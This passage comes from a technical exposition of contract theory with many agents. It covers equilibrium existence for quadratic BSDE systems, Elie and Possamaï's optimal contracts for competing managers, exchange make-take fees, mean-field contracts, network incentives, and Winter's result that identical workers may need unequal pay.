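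Xing and Žitković (2016), in *A class of globally solvable Markovian quadratic BSDE systems and applications*, solve the joint system when the final payoffs depend only on where the projects end. They look for a function of all the agents' values that tends to rise whenever the sensitivities are large. If the values stay bounded, this function can rise only so far, which limits the total size of the sensitivities. An exponential function always works for a single equation, but for a system the function must be built to fit its particular structure. They use the method to show that Nash equilibria exist in two games, one of which involves "cooperation and hindrance" between players. The method requires final payoffs without jumps, so it does not cover a bonus for reaching a target.

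In the setting of Xing and Žitković and of Elie and Possamaï, effort changes the probabilities of the projects' possible histories. *Global existence for quadratic FBSDE systems and application to stochastic differential games* (2021) extends Xing and Žitković's existence result to games in which effort moves the projects directly. These games are harder to solve because the equation for the agents' values is coupled with another for the projects. *Multidimensional quadratic BSDEs with weak interactions and their applications in mean-field games* (2026) proves that a system has exactly one solution within a certain bounded set if the agents affect each other only weakly.

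Wang's result is stronger for the game it covers, which has two players and one source of noise. An equilibrium exists for every bounded final payoff, even if the payoff jumps or depends on the whole history, and even if the players' payoffs are opposed. The Lazear-Rosen contest with σ = 0.25 and a prize gap of 0.886 had no equilibrium in definite efforts. If the two contestants can watch the gap between their totals all year and adjust their efforts, Wang's theorem gives exactly one equilibrium, in which each nets about 0.087 more than the losing prize.

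Wang also shows how an equilibrium can fail to exist. Suppose each player's cost depends on the gap between their own effort and a multiple of the other's, with multiples S₁₂ and S₂₁. If S₁₂·S₂₁ is not 1, every bounded payoff has an equilibrium. If both multiples are 1, each player wants to exceed the other's effort by an amount equal to their own sensitivity, much like the managers with θ = 2, and almost no bounded payoff has an equilibrium.

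None of these theorems covers the general model of competing managers. Even if the principal caps everyone's pay, the managers' comparison of their results is unbounded because the results are normally distributed. Theorems about bounded final values therefore do not apply directly. According to *Systems of quadratic BSDEs with unbounded terminal data*, Shige Peng posed the solvability of such systems as an open problem.

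### Which equilibrium the agents play

When a contract has several equilibria, Elie and Possamaï's agents play the one that ranks highest in their agreed order, with ties broken in the principal's favor. Their example ranks equilibria by the agents' total utility, although the printed inequality is reversed. A contract is admissible only if some equilibrium ranks highest, which is slightly stronger than requiring that an equilibrium exist.

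The rule assumes that the agents never fail to coordinate. In Holmström's team with a bonus for reaching an output of 2, both working and both idle were equilibria, but agents who follow the rule always work. The rule also assumes that people who would damage each other's projects can still agree on how to play, and that the principal knows what they agreed. Luo and Saigal make a similar assumption explicit by including a neutral messenger who knows everyone's actions and pay and can convince the agents that the proposed efforts form an equilibrium.

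Ranking equilibria by total utility also requires comparing one agent's utility with another's. Suppose one equilibrium gives the two managers certainty equivalents of 1 and 0, and another gives each of them 0.4. With exponential utility and r = 2, the equal outcome has the higher total utility, although the unequal one has the higher total certainty equivalent (1 against 0.8). Choosing by total utility then leaves the manager who would have received 1 with 0.4.

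How much this matters depends on how often there are several equilibria. In Wang's game, a payoff that can take only two values, such as a single bonus or a prize for one of two players, always has one equilibrium. With three or more values there can be more than one, and then there are infinitely many. With unit costs and noise, every payoff has a unique equilibrium only if the players' risk aversions multiply to 1. Payoffs with several equilibria are exceptional in a precise mathematical sense, and a small change in the payoff can always make the equilibrium unique. But the principal does not choose her contract at random, and the one she prefers could still have several equilibria.

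Elie and Possamaï show that constant efforts are an equilibrium of their optimal contract, which is linear, but they do not show that this is the only equilibrium or the one the agents would rank highest. Subtracting the constant solution leaves a system whose final value is zero, and a second equilibrium would correspond to a nonzero solution of that system. *Multidimensional quadratic BSDEs with weak interactions and their applications in mean-field games* cites a two-dimensional quadratic system with zero final value that has a nonzero solution. If the managers' system had one too, and it gave them a higher total utility, they would play it under the selection rule, and the principal would not get the efforts she planned for. She could rule this out by requiring a contract with a unique equilibrium, but Elie and Possamaï do not require this.

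## Two competing managers: the contract the principal chooses

Any contract affects the two managers' efforts only through their sensitivities, the amounts by which a one-unit rise in each project improves each manager's position. The principal can therefore choose the sensitivities first and work out the payments afterwards. Elie and Possamaï use this to replace her search over every possible payment rule with a standard problem, which in the two-manager example reduces to choosing four numbers.

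### Building a contract from sensitivities

The earlier two-step contract, which paid 4 after two rises, was worth 1 at the start. Its sensitivity was 1 in the first half-year, then 2 after a rise or 0 after a fall. We can recover the payments from these numbers by tracking an account that starts at 1 and changes each half-year by the sensitivity times the project's movement. Two rises give 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and a rise followed by a fall gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. After a first fall, the balance stays at 0.

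With effort, risk aversion and a wish to win, the account needs two corrections. Manager 1's payment is

ξ₁ = Y₀ − γ₁·(X₁ − X₂) + ∫ Z·dX − ∫ G(Z) dt,

which is the earlier equation for manager 1's value, rearranged. The second term takes back what a lead over manager 2 is worth to manager 1. The third is the account itself, and it gives manager 1 a reason to work. G(Z) is the rate at which manager 1 gains from that account after allowing for effort and risk, so subtracting it leaves manager 1 with a certainty equivalent of exactly Y₀. The principal sets Y₀ equal to the value of refusing.

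Every contract the principal may offer has this form, because Elie and Possamaï admit only contracts with an equilibrium, and each equilibrium comes with its own sensitivities. The converse may not hold, since the agents might prefer another equilibrium under a contract built from freely chosen sensitivities. Elie and Possamaï therefore calculate the best payoff over all sensitivities, treat it as an upper limit, and look for a contract that reaches it.

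The principal now has an ordinary control problem. At each moment she sees the two projects' totals and the managers' two account balances, and she sets the four sensitivities. The standard tool is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, whose solution gives the best payoff she can still get from each state. With two managers, the equation has five variables, counting time. With ten managers, it has 21, and she has 100 sensitivities to choose. Elie and Possamaï's general result assumes that this equation has a smooth solution, and they call the result "a bit disappointing" for that reason.

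### Why the best sensitivities never change

The problem is much easier if the projects' drifts and the costs of effort depend only on effort, and each manager's comparison is linear, as in γ₁·(X₁ − X₂). Suppose also that the principal is risk neutral and that refusing is worth zero to both managers. Substituting the payments into her profit gives the expected value of

∫ [ w₁·b₁ + w₂·b₂ − effort costs − (r/2)·σ²·(sum of the squared sensitivities) ] dt,

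where b₁ and b₂ are the drifts of the two projects and the weights are

w₁ = 1 + γ₁ − γ₂ and w₂ = 1 + γ₂ − γ₁.

The weight w₁ is what one more unit on project 1 is worth to the principal. She gets the unit itself. Manager 1 enjoys it by γ₁ and so accepts γ₁ less pay, while manager 2 dislikes it by γ₂ and so needs γ₂ more.

As in the Holmström-Milgrom model with one agent, nothing in the brackets depends on past results, so the principal can fix the best sensitivities in advance. The term ∫ Z·dX is then the sum of each sensitivity times its project's final value, so pay is linear in the two final values. These constant sensitivities also solve the managers' equations, so the contract is admissible and reaches the upper limit.

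This is Theorem 4.2 in Elie and Possamaï, which covers any number of agents, correlated projects and a risk-averse principal. With more than two agents, the weight on a project is 1 plus its manager's competition index minus the average index of the others. If costs or noise change over the year in a known way, the best sensitivities change with the date, as the one-agent slope does, but they still do not depend on results.

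This argument works only if the comparison is linear. If a manager cared only about being ahead, not by how much, a unit of progress would matter a lot when the projects were close but hardly at all when one was far ahead. The best sensitivities would then depend on the gap between the projects.

### The contract in the example

In the example, a manager with sensitivity z to a project puts an effort of z/k into it. For each manager and each project, the principal therefore chooses z to maximise

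w·z/k − z²/(2k) − (r/2)·σ²·z²,

where w is the project's weight. The answer is

z = w/(1 + k·r·σ²),

which is the one-agent slope multiplied by the weight. Both managers have the same sensitivity to a given project, because either can move it at the same cost.

If k = 1, r = 2 and σ² = 1, and the competition index is 0.5 for manager 1 and 0 for manager 2, the weights are 1.5 for project 1 and 0.5 for project 2.

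| | Project 1 | Project 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each manager's sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Part that manager 1's wish to win supplies | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Slope of manager 1's pay | 0 | 0.667 |
| Slope of manager 2's pay | 0.5 | 0.167 |

Manager 1 earns nothing extra for project 1 and 0.667 for each unit on project 2. Manager 1 already wants to beat manager 2, and so needs no payment to work on project 1. Of the 0.667, 0.5 only stops manager 1 from damaging project 2, and the remaining 0.167 is a reason to help it. Manager 2 earns three times as much for a unit on project 1 as for one on project 2, and so puts three times as much effort into project 1.

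On average, project 1 ends at 1 and project 2 at 0.333. Manager 1 receives 0.667·X₂ − 0.139, which averages 0.083, and manager 2 receives 0.5·X₁ + 0.167·X₂ − 0.139, which averages 0.417. The principal keeps 0.833 on average.

If the two indices are equal, whatever their level, both weights are 1, every sensitivity is one third and the principal's payoff is 0.667. She does best with a common contract in this case. When both indices are zero, that contract pays each manager one third of each project's result. When both are 0.5, it pays 0.833 per unit of the other manager's result and deducts 0.167 per unit of the manager's own.

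When the managers' indices differ, the principal does better with personalised contracts. If she had to offer both managers the same linear rule when their indices are 0.5 and 0, her best choice would pay 0.083 per unit of a manager's own result and 0.583 per unit of the other's. Her payoff would be 0.792, about 0.04 less than with personalised contracts.

In the first best, the principal dictates efforts of w/k, so each manager puts 1.5 into project 1 and 0.5 into project 2. Pay then only has to cover the cost of effort and remove risk. Manager 2 gets a flat 1.25, and manager 1 gets 1.25 − 0.5·(X₁ − X₂), which exactly offsets his pleasure or pain from the final gap between X₁ and X₂. The principal's payoff is 2.5, three times what she gets when effort is hidden. The second-best contract keeps the same offset and adds, for each manager, a slope of 0.5 on project 1 and 0.167 on project 2.

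A risk-averse principal would also use pay to pass on some of her own risk. If her risk aversion is 2, like the managers', each sensitivity rises from one third of the project's weight to three sevenths. Possamaï and Élie (2015) make the same point for one agent in *Optimal contracting for a system of interacting Agents*, the slides for a talk on the model. The agent's share of the output is higher when effort is hidden than in the first best.

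The slides and the 2016 preprint both have sign errors in some formulas for the two-manager case. In the printed first best, manager 2 damages both projects even when neither manager cares about winning. In the preprint's hidden-effort version, a manager who gains from a colleague's project works to damage it. The printed price of the principal's own risk also wrongly rises when she gives the managers a larger share of the projects. The results above follow from the model with the signs corrected.

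### Paying a manager to fail

If manager 1's index exceeds manager 2's by more than 1, the weight on project 2 is negative. The principal wants project 2 to do badly, because each unit it loses pleases manager 1 by more than the unit was worth. Elie and Possamaï point out that manager 2 may then work against their own project. The table shows what happens in the example as manager 1's index rises while manager 2's stays at zero.

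| Index of manager 1 | Average result of project 1 | Average result of project 2 | Average pay of manager 1 | Average pay of manager 2 | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 1.333 | 0 | −0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| 1.5 | 1.667 | −0.333 | −1.917 | 1.083 | 2.167 |

Elie and Possamaï explain that making sure a very competitive manager wins costs less than paying that manager a higher salary. The table supports this and shows that the principal's gain comes entirely from a lower wage bill. The two projects together yield 1.333 in every row, because the weights always add up to 2 and effort moves from one project to the other.

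When manager 1's index is 0.5, the average lead of 0.667 is worth 0.333 to manager 1, who accepts that much less pay. But both managers bear more effort and risk because their work is now lopsided, so the principal must pay them an extra 0.167. Her net gain is 0.167. With an index of 1.5, manager 1 pays the firm 1.917 on average for the pleasure of winning, and the principal uses some of that money to pay manager 2 to lose.

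### Should the principal hire unlike managers?

Elie and Possamaï conclude that a firm should hire people whose appetites for competition differ, and never identical ones. In the example with a risk-neutral principal, her payoff is

2·(1 + (γ₁ − γ₂)²)/(k·(1 + k·r·σ²)).

Identical managers are therefore her worst choice. Only the difference between the indices matters, because one manager's lead is the other's deficit and equal tastes cancel out. Two managers with indices of 1 and 0.5 are worth as much to her as two with indices of 0.5 and 0, and two equally competitive managers are worth no more than two indifferent ones.

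This conclusion depends on which manager runs which project. Suppose project 1 has a noise variance of 1.5 and project 2 a variance of 0.5. Identical managers would give the principal a payoff of 0.75. If one manager has an index of 0.5 and the other an index of 0, her payoff is 0.688 when the first manager runs the noisier project and 1.188 when the two swap projects. Possamaï and Élie conclude that the more competitive agents should run the less volatile projects. A principal who cannot choose who runs which project may prefer two identical managers to two who differ slightly.

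Elie and Possamaï's formula for the first best also contradicts the word "never". When the projects are noisy enough relative to what effort achieves, the formula gives an ideal difference between the managers' indices, which is zero if the two projects are alike. For example, if the principal and the managers all have a risk aversion of 2 and each project has a noise variance of 4, her certainty equivalent is −0.667 with identical managers and −0.833 with indices of 0.5 and 0. This exception matters little in practice, because a principal who could drop the projects would do so. If two identical projects are worth running, she still does better with unlike managers.

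A larger difficulty is that with a risk-neutral principal the gain has no limit. If manager 1's index were 10, the principal would earn 67.3 from projects that together yield 1.333, and manager 1 would pay her almost 100 a year on average. Limited liability would rule this out. Manager 1's average pay is negative once the index exceeds about 0.58. Smaller differences between the managers' indexes avoid negative average pay, but the linear contracts still require a manager to pay the firm after bad enough luck.

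The principal's gain also depends on what the managers could get elsewhere. Elie and Possamaï assume that a competitive manager's outside options are no better than anyone else's. But if a rival firm would also arrange for manager 1 to win, manager 1's outside option is worth more, and any increase in its value reduces the principal's gain by the same amount. In the example, the gain from hiring manager 1 disappears once that option is worth more than 0.167.

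The pleasure of winning may also depend on how the manager wins. Half of manager 1's average lead comes from manager 2, who earns more for helping project 1 than for running project 2. The model assumes that manager 1 enjoys this part of the lead as much as the rest. But the model's contracts are public, so manager 1 would know about the arrangement and might enjoy that part less.

Elie and Possamaï also argue that competitiveness is good for society, because the principal gains and every agent ends up as well off as before. This is correct if the surplus includes the pleasure of winning. If that pleasure is left out, the surplus is output minus the costs of effort and risk, which falls from 0.667 to 0.5 when manager 1's index rises from 0 to 0.5.

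### When the principal does not know who is competitive

The contract exactly offsets each manager's wish to win, so the principal has to know how strong that wish is. Elie and Possamaï assume that she can observe it, and leave open what happens if she has to offer a menu of contracts to find out.

The principal could instead ask the managers for their indices, believe the answers and offer the contracts that would then be best. In the example, a manager who misstates their index by 0.5 ends up 0.25 worse off than if they had told the truth. Claiming to be less competitive raises the manager's average wage, but their pay no longer offsets the pain of losing.

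In the example, neither exaggerating nor playing down the index helps a manager, but this depends on the numbers chosen. If the managers' risk aversion is 1 instead of 2, manager 1 gains by claiming an index of 0.25 instead of the true 0.5. Each manager then ends up 0.0625 better off than by refusing the job, manager 2 because of the extra effort that manager 1 puts into project 1. The principal gets 1.0625 instead of 1.25. This is still more than the 1 she would get with two indifferent managers, but she loses three quarters of the gain from hiring managers who differ.

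### Comparing pay instead of results

Earlier theory mostly found that comparisons at work harm the firm. Unlike this model, it usually assumes that workers compare wages, and it assumes that they suffer from being behind more than they enjoy being ahead.

The second difference would matter even if managers compared results. Suppose each manager loses the equivalent of 0.5 for every unit by which their project trails and gains nothing from a lead. With identical managers and the efforts that were best before, the average gap between the projects is 1.13, through luck alone. One manager is always behind, so the principal has to pay an extra 0.56 on average, which cuts her payoff from 0.667 to about 0.10. She could save some of this by getting both managers to help whichever project was trailing, but pay would then no longer be linear. This cost does not arise in Elie and Possamaï's model,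 because when two managers are equally competitive, the leader gains as much from the gap as the other loses.

When workers compare wages, the principal sets the wages they compare. She can reduce envy by making them more alike, but that weakens incentives. Several papers that Elie and Possamaï cite found that this trade-off arises even when each worker's pay depends only on their own performance.

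But comparing wages need not hurt the firm. In *Contracting in Peer Networks*, DeMarzo and Kaniel studied agents who measure their wages against a weighted average of their peers' wages. If one principal commits to a public contract, the best contract protects agents against the risk of falling behind their peers, without reducing efficiency. An agent's pay then rises with a peer's output, even when common shocks would otherwise make it fall, as in the linear contract for two agents with correlated luck. The principal can also profit from differences in how much agents care about one another's pay, much as Elie and Possamaï's principal profits from unequal indices.

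These results depend on Elie and Possamaï's assumption of a single principal who commits fully to her contract. With several principals, or one who cannot commit, DeMarzo and Kaniel find a "rat race" in which agents may work even harder than in the first best, but higher wages reduce the firms' profits. Elie and Possamaï's model therefore leaves open whether the gains from competitive managers would survive if firms competed to hire them.

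### Projects that jump, and whether a best contract exists

In all these examples the projects' totals move continuously, but an accident or a large order makes a total jump. Hernández-Santibáñez proves that with jumps the principal can still choose sensitivities instead of payments, and the contract then also specifies how much an agent gains or loses at a jump of each size.

The price of this kind of risk is different. Suppose accidents arrive at a rate of one a year and the contract deducts 0.5 for each. A manager with a risk aversion of 2 needs

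(exp(2 × 0.5) − 1)/2 = 0.859

a year in fixed pay to accept this, although the deductions average only 0.5. The same figure is what the manager gains from making accidents less frequent by one a year, so it also measures the incentive to be careful.

The deduction can vary with the size of the loss. In a 2015 model of one agent who can reduce the frequency of accidents, Agostino Capponi and Christoph Frei assume that an accident lowers the agent's utility in proportion to the size of the loss, so the deduction grows more slowly than the loss. Hernández-Santibáñez argues that nothing justifies this restriction and lets the principal set the deduction separately for each size of loss. The results for several agents depend on the assumption that two agents' projects never jump at the same moment, so they don't cover a market crash that hits both managers at once.

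Hernández-Santibáñez also extends the method to other utility functions and to agents who are paid during the job. For one agent, the result completes part of Holmström and Milgrom's analysis. They had shown that a contract must have a certain form to induce a given plan of effort. They proved that this form is sufficient when the plan keeps effort constant, and conjectured that it is sufficient for other plans.

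The principal's rewritten problem may still have no solution, as with Mirrlees's penalties in a different model. When the best sensitivities are constant, a solution exists because the principal's payoff varies continuously with the sensitivities and falls without limit as they grow, due to the risk they create. When drifts or costs depend on how the projects are going, the best sensitivities come from the derivatives of her value function, which gives her best payoff from each state, and those derivatives may not exist. Random movement usually smooths such functions, but here the principal can set the sensitivities to zero, which stops the managers' account balances from moving randomly.

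Hernández-Santibáñez avoids this problem for a risk-neutral principal whose agents have exponential utility. Money already owed to the managers then affects neither their choices nor the principal's, so the equation doesn't depend on their account balances. With two managers, its only variables are time and the two projects. The paper outlines a proof that the value function is smooth and, under some further assumptions, shows that a best contract exists. Such existence results are rare even for a single agent. Hernández-Santibáñez reports that Dylan Possamaï and Nizar Touzi found gaps in the existence proof for the 2008 model by Yuliy Sannikov that revived research on contracts in continuous time.

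## How the number of agents changes the contract

With two agents, the principal can use each one's result to judge how lucky the other was. More agents give her a better measure of the luck they share, so she can strengthen everyone's incentives. But when agents also produce something together, each additional agent can weaken the others' incentives to work, and past some point a larger group earns her less.

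### Paying against the average

Suppose N identical agents each produce a result equal to their effort plus a common shock plus individual noise. The shock and the noise each have variance 1, effort a costs a²/2, and every agent has a risk aversion of 2. The principal pays each agent a slope α on their own result and a negative slope on the others' average result.

The others' average contains the whole common shock and a remnant of their own noise, with variance 1/(N − 1). An agent's own result has variance 2, and the best use of the average lowers this to

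2 − 1/(1 + 1/(N − 1)) = 1 + 1/N,

so the best slope is

α = 1/(1 + 2·(1 + 1/N)).

The best slope on the others' average is −α·(N − 1)/N. With N = 2, this is the slope in the earlier two-agent contract with a correlation of ½.

| Number of agents | Own slope | Slope on the others' average | Principal's payoff per agent | Her payoff if she uses the slopes for infinitely many agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
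| 1 | 0.2 | none | 0.100 | not applicable |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.056 |
| 11 | 0.314 | −0.286 | 0.157 | 0.156 |
| 101 | 0.331 | −0.328 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Infinitely many | 0.333 | −0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

With eleven agents, the principal gets 86% of the gain she would get from infinitely many. Adding agents does not remove each agent's own noise, so the slope never exceeds one third.

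The last column shows what happens if the principal ignores N and uses slopes of ⅓ and −⅓. With two agents she loses more than half her payoff, because she is treating one colleague's result as a perfect measure of the common shock. With eleven agents she loses 1%.

As with two agents, the best contract is the same for everyone, for any number of agents N. The contract becomes more vulnerable to collusion as N grows. Eleven agents who all agreed to slack would each choose an effort of 0.029 instead of 0.314, although a secret agreement among eleven people is harder to keep.

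### An exchange and its market makers

In that calculation, colleagues only supply information, but on a stock exchange they also share the work. Market makers are firms that offer to buy an asset at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. They earn the difference, called the spread, and risk losses if the price moves while they hold the asset. The exchange earns a fixed fee each time an investor accepts one of these offers, so it wants narrow spreads, which attract more orders.

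El Euch, Mastrolia and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal make-take fees for market making regulation*, derived the best contract for a single market maker and found that it lowers investors' trading costs. Baldacci, Possamaï and Rosenbaum (2019), in *Optimal make take fees in a multi market maker environment*, extended the model to several market makers, because three to ten typically serve an asset.

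Their contract has three parts: a fixed amount, a payment z for every order that reaches the exchange, whoever fills it, and a payment tied to the asset's price. The last part moves some of the price risk to the exchange. The exchange also sees the market makers' quotes, but Baldacci and colleagues do not let pay depend on them because they consider such a contract unrealistic.

Orders arrive less often when the fee is higher or the quotes are further from the mid-price. If there are N identical market makers, what matters is their average distance from the mid-price. In equilibrium, each market maker with the best quote sets it at a distance of

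(1/r)·ln(1 + r·s·N) − z

from the mid-price, where r is the market maker's risk aversion and s measures how weakly orders respond to quotes. A rival's quote affects a market maker's best reaction only by determining which of them has the best price.

In the paper's numerical example, s is 1 tick (the smallest price step) and r is 0.01. Before any payment z, the distance is 1.0 ticks with one market maker, 2.0 with two and 4.9 with five. The distance grows because of free riding, as in Holmström's team. A market maker who narrows their quote gives up the full amount of the narrowing on each trade, but moves the average by only 1/N of that amount.

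Each unit of z narrows the quote by one unit. The exchange cannot undo the free riding by raising z, because it has to pay z to every market maker on every order. Baldacci and colleagues note that the money available grows more slowly than the number of market makers sharing it.

More cautious market makers quote better prices in this model. With two market makers, one with a risk aversion of 0.1 quotes 1.8 ticks before any incentive, compared with 2.0 for one with 0.01. A cautious firm prefers a small gain on many trades to a large gain on few, and the contract deals with the price risk separately. Which market maker quotes the best price can change during the day, because one that has sold too much will discourage further buyers and let a rival offer the best selling price.

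In the paper's simulations of a ten-minute session, moving from one market maker to two widened the spread, reduced the number of orders and raised trading costs. The exchange's profit still rose, mainly because a market maker with a rival earns less without a contract and so accepts a contract that pays it less. With a fixed fee, profit was highest with two market makers. When the exchange cut the fee as more firms joined, profit was highest with three, and the exchange still earned more with up to four than with one.

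The exact numbers depend on how Baldacci and colleagues model orders. They give each best quote a weight of 1/N, which creates the free riding, and their equilibrium has none of the undercutting that narrows spreads when firms compete for the same trade. The number of market makers that is best for the exchange is also not best for investors, who paid less to trade in the simulations when there was only one market maker.

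Baldacci and colleagues assume that z is the same for every market maker, partly because the exchange may not know how risk-averse each firm is and partly because this makes the equilibrium easy to compute. They describe the result as one contract for all, but the fixed and price-related parts of their formula vary with each firm's risk aversion. The model therefore does not show that the exchange should treat all market makers alike.

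### One agent who stands for the crowd

With thousands of agents, solving for every best reaction at once is impractical. Mean-field games, which two groups of mathematicians introduced independently in the mid-2000s, replace the crowd with one representative agent, who is too small to affect the distribution of results and so takes it as given. In equilibrium, the agent's effort is the best response to that distribution, and if everyone makes that effort, their results produce the same distribution.

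The fruit pickers' relative pay scheme is a simple example. A worker who picks y kilos an hour earns w·y/ȳ, where ȳ is the average, and has a picking cost of k·y²/2. A worker who ignores their own effect on the average picks w/(k·ȳ) kilos an hour. If w/k is 100, a worker who expects an average of 8 kilos picks 12.5, and one who expects 12.5 picks 8. Workers pick the average they expect only when that average is 10. The exact equilibrium for 40 workers is 9.87 kilos, so ignoring each worker's effect on the average gives an error of about 1%.

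A principal can then choose the contract that leads to the distribution she likes best. *A tale of a Principal and many many Agents* solves this problem for agents who work in continuous time. Each competing agent adds variables to the principal's equation. With infinitely many agents, the equation's unknown is a function of a distribution. This equation is harder to solve in general, but it has explicit solutions in special cases. In the paper's examples, the best contract for N agents approaches the best contract for infinitely many agents as N grows.

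Having many agents also makes a risk-averse principal behave almost as if she were risk neutral, provided she cares about their average result and their noise is independent. If each agent's noise has variance 1, the average of 100 results has a variance of only 0.01. She therefore has little reason to pass her own risk on to the agents. A common shock does not average out, so it still matters to her however many agents she hires.

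*Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2023) gives a more general reason to trust the limit. It allows each agent's pay to depend on the others' results in almost any way, and proves that the principal's problem with n agents converges to the problem with one representative agent. When n is large, the principal therefore loses little by letting pay depend on the others only through the overall distribution of their results and efforts, without regard to which colleague produced which result.

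Agents can also move between a few states instead of producing a numerical result. In Carmona and Wang's *Finite-State Contract Theory with a Principal and a Field of Agents*, the agents affect one another only through the share of the population in each state. The companion paper, *A Probabilistic Approach to Extended Finite State Mean Field Games* (2018), suggests epidemics and cyber security as applications.

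Suppose each computer is either safe or infected, and its owner does not mind an infection. An infected computer recovers at a rate of 1 per year. A safe one catches the infection at a rate of 2p(1 − a) per year, where p is the share of computers already infected and a is the owner's effort, which costs a²/2 per year. Without a contract, owners make no effort, and in the long run half the computers are infected. If the principal pays every owner 0.447 for each year their computer is safe, effort settles at 0.2 and the infected share at 37.5%. Owners who expected half the computers to be infected would choose an effort of 0.24, but that effort would reduce the infected share to about 34%, so their expectation would be wrong.

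### Electricity customers and the weather

An electricity producer wants her customers to use less power at peak times and to keep their use steadier, because rapid changes in demand are expensive to meet. She can see how much each household uses but not how hard it tries to save, and cold weather raises everyone's use at once. Élie, Hubert and colleagues (2019), in *Mean-field moral hazard for optimal energy demand response management*, studied the contract she should offer to a very large number of identical households.

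Élie and colleagues assume that the principal cannot tie pay to the weather. Under French rules, she also cannot compare a household with a particular neighbour, but she can use anonymous statistics. The best contract rewards a household for using less than the average of the others and pays for steadier use. Comparing households with the average indirectly adjusts for the weather, and Élie and colleagues prove that she would do no better if she could write the weather into the contract.

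A risk-neutral producer completely removes the effect of weather from customers' pay, while a risk-averse producer leaves some of it in to share her own risk with them. If she is as risk-averse as her customers, they bear half of the weather risk.

The households' best-reaction functions are flat, as in the Holmström-Milgrom example with two agents, so the contracts in this family have exactly one equilibrium.

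Élie and colleagues compared this contract with the best contract that ignores other households, using parameters that earlier researchers had fitted to a London pricing trial. Its gains over that contract depend on how much of the variation in use comes from the weather, and the table gives the largest gains.

| Largest increase in | Risk-neutral producer | Risk-averse producer |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's utility | 50% | 15% |
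| Effort to reduce average use | 50% | 30% |
| Reduction in variability | 4% | 3% |

These are calculations from the model, not trial results. The gains have the same cause as those in the N-agent example, where comparing results raised the slope from 0.2 to at most 0.333. Without a common shock, the producer gains nothing from the comparison.

The model may misjudge how people react to being compared. Élie and colleagues cite a study by Dolan and Metcalfe in which households used 7% less energy on average when they were compared with similar households or paid to save. Telling people what others used was enough to make them use less, but in the model this information has no effect on effort.

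### When agents differ in influence

The electricity producer offers one contract because her customers are identical and she may not discriminate between them, not because there are many of them. The large number of households lets her ignore each one's effect on the average, and because the equilibrium is unique, she doesn't need to favour some households to get the behaviour she wants.

In *Contracting a Crowd of Heterogeneous Agents*, Alonso Alvarez, Bayraktar and Ekren (2026) consider a network of agents who differ in how many projects they influence. Each agent's project grows with the agent's own effort and with the size of other agents' projects. The agents and the principal are risk neutral, and effort a costs a²/2.

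Each agent's best slope equals the total value of one more unit of their output, including what it adds to everyone else's projects by the end of the job. The agent's equilibrium effort equals this slope. The contract also deducts the growth that comes from other agents' projects, so nobody earns money for a colleague's work.

Suppose half the agents are leaders and half are followers, and the job lasts one year. Each follower's project grows at a rate equal to the follower's effort plus the average size of the leaders' projects. Followers influence nobody, so their slope is always 1. A unit that a leader produces at time t adds 1 − t to the followers' projects by the end of the year, so the leaders' slope is 2 − t. It falls from 2 to 1 over the year because later work has less time to add to the followers' projects.

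With these slopes, the principal nets 0.83 per agent if all projects start at zero and refusing the contract is worth nothing. She would net 0.79 per agent if she had to give everyone the same slope at each moment.

Alonso Alvarez and colleagues prove that an agent who influences every project at least as much as another agent does should get a slope at least as steep. They also compare four kinds of network with the same total influence. The first row below adds a benchmark in which everyone influences everyone equally.

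| Network | Variance of influence across agents | Principal's payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 0 | 1.60 |
| Neighbours influence one another | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| One hierarchy | 0.31 | 1.53 |
| Separate teams, each with a hierarchy | 0.49 | 1.69 |
| Small influential core | 0.97 | 1.84 |

Concentrated influence usually helps the principal, because she can direct strong incentives at a few people. The single hierarchy is an exception because those at the top mainly influence people who have little influence themselves, so the effects of their work do not spread much further.

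With a finite group of N agents, the principal can give each agent the contract slope that an agent in the same position would get in an infinite crowd. Alonso Alvarez and colleagues prove that every agent accepts these contracts, that the contracts lead to exactly one equilibrium, and that the principal loses at most C/N per agent compared with the best contracts for that group, where C does not depend on N.

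The loss shrinks faster than this. The agents' efforts differ from the best ones by an amount of order 1/N, and the principal's payoff is quadratic in effort, so she loses only order 1/N². The same holds in the N-agent example with a common shock, where using the slopes for infinitely many agents lowers her payoff by 0.0016 per agent with 11 agents and by 0.00002 with 101.

This result justifies using one formula for everyone, with position as an input, but not a common contract, because a leader and a follower with equal results would earn different amounts. The principal also has to know the network, although small errors in her estimate of it change the best contracts only slightly.

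The assumption of risk neutrality matters more. The principal can afford the leaders' slope of up to 2 only because she takes the money back through a lower fixed payment. A leader's pay averages 1.17 with a standard deviation of 1.53, so about 22% of leaders would end the year owing her money. Limited liability forbids such debts, and risk-averse leaders would need extra pay to accept the risk. Alonso Alvarez and colleagues leave risk aversion and common shocks to future work, so their model omits the shared luck that made comparisons valuable to the electricity producer.

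## Identical workers paid unequally: when the desired equilibrium must be the only one

In a network of agents, leaders' pay rises faster with output than followers' pay does, because leaders' output is worth more to the principal. Winter showed that even identical agents can need unequal pay when the principal wants the only equilibrium to be the one in which everyone works.

### Two workers who wait for each other

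In Winter's model, each worker has one task, and the project succeeds only if all the tasks do. A worker who makes an effort, at a cost of c, always completes the task, while one who shirks completes it with probability α. The principal sees only whether the whole project succeeds, so she promises each worker a bonus for success and pays nothing for failure.

Suppose there are two workers, c is 1 and α is ½. The project succeeds with probability 1 if both work, ½ if one works and ¼ if neither does. If the other worker works, a worker's own effort adds ½ to the chance of success, so a bonus of 2 just covers its cost. If the other shirks, the same effort adds only ¼, and the bonus has to be 4. (A worker who is exactly indifferent works in this example. Otherwise the principal would have to add a penny.)

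With a bonus of 2 each, both working is an equilibrium, but so is both shirking. When both shirk, each worker gets 0.5 on average and would net nothing by working alone. Holmström's team bonus with two equilibria had the same fault. Each worker nets 1 when both work and only 0.5 when both shirk, so they aren't conspiring against the principal. They shirk because neither wants to be the only one working.

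The principal can remove the bad equilibrium by promising one worker 4. That worker will work whatever the other does, and the other, knowing this, will work for 2. The total is 6. If the bonuses have to be equal, she must pay each worker 4, or 8 in total, because at any lower bonus neither would work if the other didn't.

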